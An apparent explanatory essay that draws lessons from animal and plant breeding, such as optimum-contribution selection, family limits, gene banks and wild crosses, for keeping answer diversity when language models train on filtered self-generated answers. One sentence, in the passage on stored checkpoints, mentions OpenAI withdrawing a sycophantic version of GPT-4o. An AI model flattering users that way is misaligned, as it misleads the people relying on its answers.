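The reported gains depend on the comparison. *A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm* says that early simulations found up to 60% more genetic gain than truncation selection at the same rate of inbreeding. In *Expected increases in genetic merit from using optimized contributions*, Avendaño, Villanueva and Woolliams (2003) applied the method to the pedigrees of two British breeds. They forecast that a single round of selection would produce 17% more progress in Meatlinc sheep and 30% more in Aberdeen Angus cattle at the breeds' existing rates of inbreeding.

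Recent simulations that let inbreeding differ between methods show smaller gains in merit, because part of the benefit appears as lower inbreeding. In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 generations with 1,000 candidates in each. Capping the males' contributions gave 2.3% more gain and 10% less inbreeding than truncation selection. A stricter version that also planned the matings gave 4.5% more gain and 26% less inbreeding, but it was up to 1.8% behind at first and took about 25 generations to catch up. In *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, the method changed genetic gain by −1.0% to +2.1% and slowed inbreeding by 3% to 10%.

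Breeders were slow to adopt optimum-contribution selection. In 2015, *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised* (Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues) described it as "not widely used", mainly because breeders could not carry out the ideal matings. For example, a sow has a whole litter even if the optimum is one piglet. In 2026, Pook and colleagues called the method the gold standard in livestock breeding, but noted that many programmes have to simplify it.

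Howard, Pong-Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Selective advantage of implementing optimal contributions selection*, followed a commercial pig line that adopted optimal contributions selection between 2002 and 2005. In theory, this method does better than truncation selection because it favours animals that surpass their parents' average, whereas truncation selection tends to select whole families. The records for sows gave some support to this, but too few boars became parents for a clear result. Even with the method in place, one boar sired 1,419 offspring and accounted for 63.5% of the inbreeding expected from the animals born in 2006.

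Simplified versions of the method work well if they keep the right information. In simulations by Henryon and colleagues, most kept between 67% and 99% of the method's extra long-term gain. The versions that failed kept at most 46%, and one of them ignored young animals already born from earlier matings. A developer who limits similarity within each round but ignores the answers kept in previous rounds would make the same omission.

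### What relatedness between two answers could mean

Two answers could count as related because they respond to the same prompt, use similar words or solve a problem by the same method. Breeders care about relatedness because two related parents supply many of the same genes, so using both adds less diversity than using two unrelated animals. By that standard, the best measure for answers is K_ij from the equation for generalisation, which measures how much more likely answer i becomes when the model trains on answer j. If K_ij is high, the two answers change the weights in nearly the same direction.

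Calculating K_ij requires a gradient for every answer, so a developer would probably use a substitute that takes less compute. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, can estimate how similar two answers are in meaning.

How similarity is measured could affect progress as well as diversity. Henryon, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared controlling inbreeding with family trees and with DNA in *Pedigree relationships to control inbreeding in optimum-contribution selection realise more genetic gain*. Using family trees produced more genetic gain at the same true rate of inbreeding, probably because selection makes animals' DNA more alike at the useful genes, so a cap based on DNA limits some of the change the breeder wants. In model training, correct answers also resemble each other partly because they are correct. A developer could reduce this problem by comparing the answers'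 methods and ignoring their final results.

With similarities S_ij between 0 and 1, and each answer's similarity to itself set at 1, a contribution cap on a candidate pool would be

maximise Σᵢ cᵢrᵢ, subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼS_ij ≤ C

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i and cᵢ is its weight in training. Dividing 1 by the double sum gives an effective number of distinct answers. Suppose a filter keeps four answers to a prompt. Three are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the fourth. With equal weights, the four amount to only 1.6 distinct answers. Giving the unusual answer half the weight raises the number to 1.9.

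This would be easier to carry out than a breeding plan, because a developer can give an answer any fraction of the training weight. Comparing answers to the same prompt would also take little compute, since 10,000 prompts with 16 answers each produce only 1.2 million pairs. Comparing answers to different prompts would need a rougher method, such as grouping answers and capping each group. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a cap in reward filtering.

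### Limits per family and per prompt

A breeder can protect diversity more simply by limiting how many parents come from one family. In the experiment on wheel-running mice, the researchers chose the best male and female runner from each family. When every family contributes the same number of parents, the effective population size is about twice what it would be if family sizes varied by chance.

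Selecting only within families can greatly reduce the response to selection, because half the genetic variation lies between families of full siblings and goes unused. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is about 54% of the usual response at the same selection intensity. By Robertson's formula, the final limit would be only about 8% higher, because the larger population size barely makes up for the smaller initial response.

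A partial limit can sacrifice much less genetic progress. *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed* (Leroy, Danchin-Burge and Verrier, 2011) simulated a dairy breed in which each bull that sired breeding bulls was replaced by one of his sons. After four generations, average kinship was 11% instead of 12%, and genetic progress was almost the same.

The equivalent in training is to keep one answer per prompt. This usually gives up less useful selection than in breeding, because differences in score between prompts mostly reflect their difficulty. In EvolveSearch, Zhang and colleagues kept only one attempt per question and got better accuracy than without this rule, using 2,000 training examples in each case. They did not measure whether the model's later answers were more varied, and the rule also favoured attempts with more searches, which may have improved accuracy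 for reasons unrelated to diversity.

Older evidence supports removing near-duplicates. In 2023, Zheng Yuan and colleagues trained models on correct solutions the models had generated for school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions with different sequences of calculations. Models improved more when the training set contained more distinct solutions. Pooling solutions from several models raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to 49.3%, compared with 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This was a single round, so it does not show how well the method preserves variety over many rounds.

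### Diversity as part of the score

Breeders can also include relatedness as a trait in the selection index. In Pook and colleagues' simulation, a weight of 17.5% on low relatedness raised the gain after 50 generations by 4.3% and lowered inbreeding by 15.8%, with no early loss. The result depended on measuring each candidate's relatedness to the animals with the highest breeding values. Measuring relatedness to the whole population worked less well, probably because an animal can differ from the average without carrying anything the best parents lack.

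Developers have tried similar terms in RL. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DRIFT, a method for image generators that adds a bonus based on how much each image differs from the others made from the same prompt. DRIFT also adds random noise to the prompts and trains on a cluster of similar images to avoid extreme rewards. Its images were 4% to 81% more diverse than those of competing methods at the same level of reward, and their rewards were 14% to 56% higher at the same level of diversity.

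The bonus in the DRIFT paper, added up over the steps of making an image, becomes a reward for how different the finished image is. It therefore works like an ordinary index weight, and an unusual image could beat a better one. This contradicts the paper's argument that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

Tianjian Li and colleagues (2025) reduced that risk for language models in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of how much its meaning differed from the other answers to the same prompt, so an unusual but bad answer still scored low. Their models gave better and more varied answers than models trained on quality alone, and solved more competition mathematics problems, both with one attempt and with many. A filter could use the same combined score, but these experiments used online RL,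 so the effect on repeated filtering is unknown.

### Separate lines and merged models

Dividing a population into isolated lines preserves variation because chance fixes different variants in different lines. Even if ten lines each lost all their internal variation through drift, together they would still hold about 90% of the original variation as differences between lines.

Maize breeders deliberately use such differences. They produce uniform lines by self-pollinating plants for several generations, then cross two unrelated lines. The inbred lines yield poorly, but the hybrid yields far more, partly because each line supplies working copies of genes that are damaged in the other. Hybrids grew from under 10% of Iowa's maize crop in 1935 to more than 90% in 1939. However, maintaining several lines leaves the breeder with fewer candidates to select from in each.

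Developers can fine-tune several copies of a model separately and average their weights. In each round of *WARP* (2024), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues ran RL several times from the same model, merged the results, moved the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model, and started the next round from there. This gave higher rewards for the same distance from the original model. Cohere built *Command A* (2025) partly by merging models it had trained separately for areas such as code and mathematics.

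These projects mainly tested quality, so they are weak evidence that merging preserves variety. Averaging also produces only one model, whereas a cross produces many different offspring. Training on answers pooled from several models, as Zheng Yuan and colleagues did, is closer to a cross. Either way, the developer pays to train or run several models.

### Wild stock and outside data

If a population no longer has a useful gene, a breeder can look for it in old varieties or wild relatives. In the 1970s, breeders at the International Rice Research Institute screened thousands of rice samples for resistance to grassy stunt virus. They found strong resistance in one sample of a wild species, *Oryza nivara*, and bred it into high-yielding varieties.

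The first cross with a wild plant is half wild, and each further cross to the modern variety halves the wild share, to about 6% after three more crosses. Over those generations, the breeder keeps only plants with the resistance and recovers the yield that the first cross lost.

A developer can similarly add human writing or answers from the base model. Suppose 10% of each round's training data consists of unfiltered answers from the original model, and the next model reproduces the mixture exactly. If the filter halves the frequency of a rare approach every round, that frequency would settle at about 18% of its original level, whereas without the added data it would fall to 0.1% after ten rounds.

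But the unfiltered answers also lower quality. If filtering adds the same amount of quality in every round, the model stops improving once its total gain equals nine rounds of filtering. A fixed share of original data can therefore itself cause a plateau, and a developer might do better to add such data only when variety is low.

Outside answers restored the spread in the stalled value dynamics run. But in Yoon and colleagues' image generation experiments, neither mixing in real images nor reusing the generated images from all earlier rounds stopped the decline. The calculation above assumes exact copying, whereas their generator added new errors in every round.

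A penalty for moving away from the original model only partly substitutes for outside data. The DRIFT paper explains that the penalty acts only on outputs the model still generates. Once the model has stopped producing a kind of output, training does almost nothing to bring it back.

### Gene banks and stored checkpoints

Gene banks keep frozen semen, embryos or seeds. Farmers of Abondance cattle, a dairy breed from the French Alps, used frozen semen from one to breed again from Naif, a bull born in 1977 whose family line had died out. Jacques, Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Reintroducing genetic diversity in populations from cryopreserved material*, report that he sired 33 calves between 2004 and 2009. Among cattle born in 2017, descendants of these calves had average inbreeding of 8.0%, compared with 8.7% for the others. Naif's genes for milk production lagged behind those of modern cattle,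 but breeders closed the gap within a few years by mating him with elite cows. His descendants also did better on reproductive traits, which breeders had selected for less strongly in the past.

Stored semen preserves little diversity if the breeder keeps selecting as before. In one of Leroy and colleagues' simulations, bulls from the founding generation sired 40% of the young bulls in generation 9. By then the herd's main trait had risen by 6.7 genetic standard deviations, so the founders' sons started more than three standard deviations behind. None became a sire, and the founders' genes soon disappeared. When the breeders instead kept a son of every sire, the founders still supplied 6.8% of the genes three generations later, and average kinship was 10% instead of 12%.

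The same could happen to answers from an old model. If a developer adds them to the candidate pool and the filter rejects them all, they have no effect on the next model. The developer would have to reserve places for them or choose ones that score well. In the stalled value dynamics run, the judge presumably preferred some of the added answers.

A checkpoint is in some ways a better archive than a gene bank. It preserves the whole model exactly and can produce any number of answers, while a French gene bank typically holds about 200 doses of semen per bull. A breeder can't recover a gene that no living animal or stored sample carries, but developers can return to a saved model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

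Developers who save old checkpoints still need to worry about losing diversity. A stored checkpoint does nothing for the current model, and going back to it gives up everything the model has learned since. Restarting from it does not help if the training data have already narrowed, as happened with Yoon and colleagues' image generator.

A developer can, however, cross an old checkpoint with the current model by averaging their weights. Xingyu Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. As they fine-tuned models on reasoning problems, the success rate rose with one attempt but fell with many. Merging the latest weights with those of an early checkpoint recovered almost all of the loss and also improved the one-attempt rate. The merged model then learned more from RL with less data. This is the best evidence that a checkpoint can restore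 variation without giving up recent gains, although it comes from ordinary fine-tuning rather than many rounds of filtering.

Control lines, such as the broiler line preserved from 1957, preserve old stock and provide a comparison. A control line requires housing and labour and slowly changes through genetic drift, whereas a frozen checkpoint costs almost nothing to keep and does not drift. However, a frozen checkpoint does not replace a copy trained on randomly kept answers.

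### Whether diversity is worth its cost

Some ways of preserving diversity take too long to benefit most breeders. One of Pook and colleagues' schemes gave extra weight to rare useful variants. It produced 1.6% more gain over 50 generations but was behind for the first 25, which is more than 60 years in dairy cattle. Using 30% fewer parents instead raised the gain by up to 10% after 15 generations, and that advantage took between 35 and 50 generations to disappear.

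But preserving diversity doesn't always slow early progress. Pook and colleagues also searched for the best combination of methods when early gains counted for more. The resulting plan used about a third as many parents as the standard plan, but managed relatedness among them carefully. It gained 31% more in the first generation and 5% more after 50 generations, with 10% less inbreeding at the end. The plan was tuned to the simulation, so a real programme would probably gain less.

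The benefit may come sooner in language models, because some self-trained models have stalled within two or three rounds. Dang and colleagues and Tianjian Li and colleagues both improved single-attempt results while preserving variety, so their methods did not appear to reduce quality. The benefit is likely to be larger for open-ended requests, such as story ideas, than for questions with one right answer.

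Diversity benefits breeders partly by limiting the harm from inbreeding, which has no counterpart in model training. In farmed red tilapia, each additional percentage point of inbreeding reduced body weight by 1.6%, according to *Inbreeding and its genetic and evolutionary consequences in red tilapia*. Such harm depends on paired copies of genes, which a model does not have. Pook and colleagues simulated a trait that inbreeding does not harm in this way, so their gains of around 5% are a better guide to the benefit of diversity alone.

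Preserved diversity also helps if the goal changes, but an archive may add little to the variation left in the current population. Leroy and colleagues simulated a herd in which selection for production had damaged a second trait, such as fertility. While breeders selected only for production, the second trait fell by 0.3 genetic standard deviations per generation. When they gave both traits equal weight, it rose by 0.4, using only the variation left in the herd. Adding stored semen from earlier bulls improved it by only another 0.06. A developer who wants to reverse an unwanted change in a model should therefore probably correct the reward first, and bring in older answers if the current model no longer produces any that score higher under the new reward.
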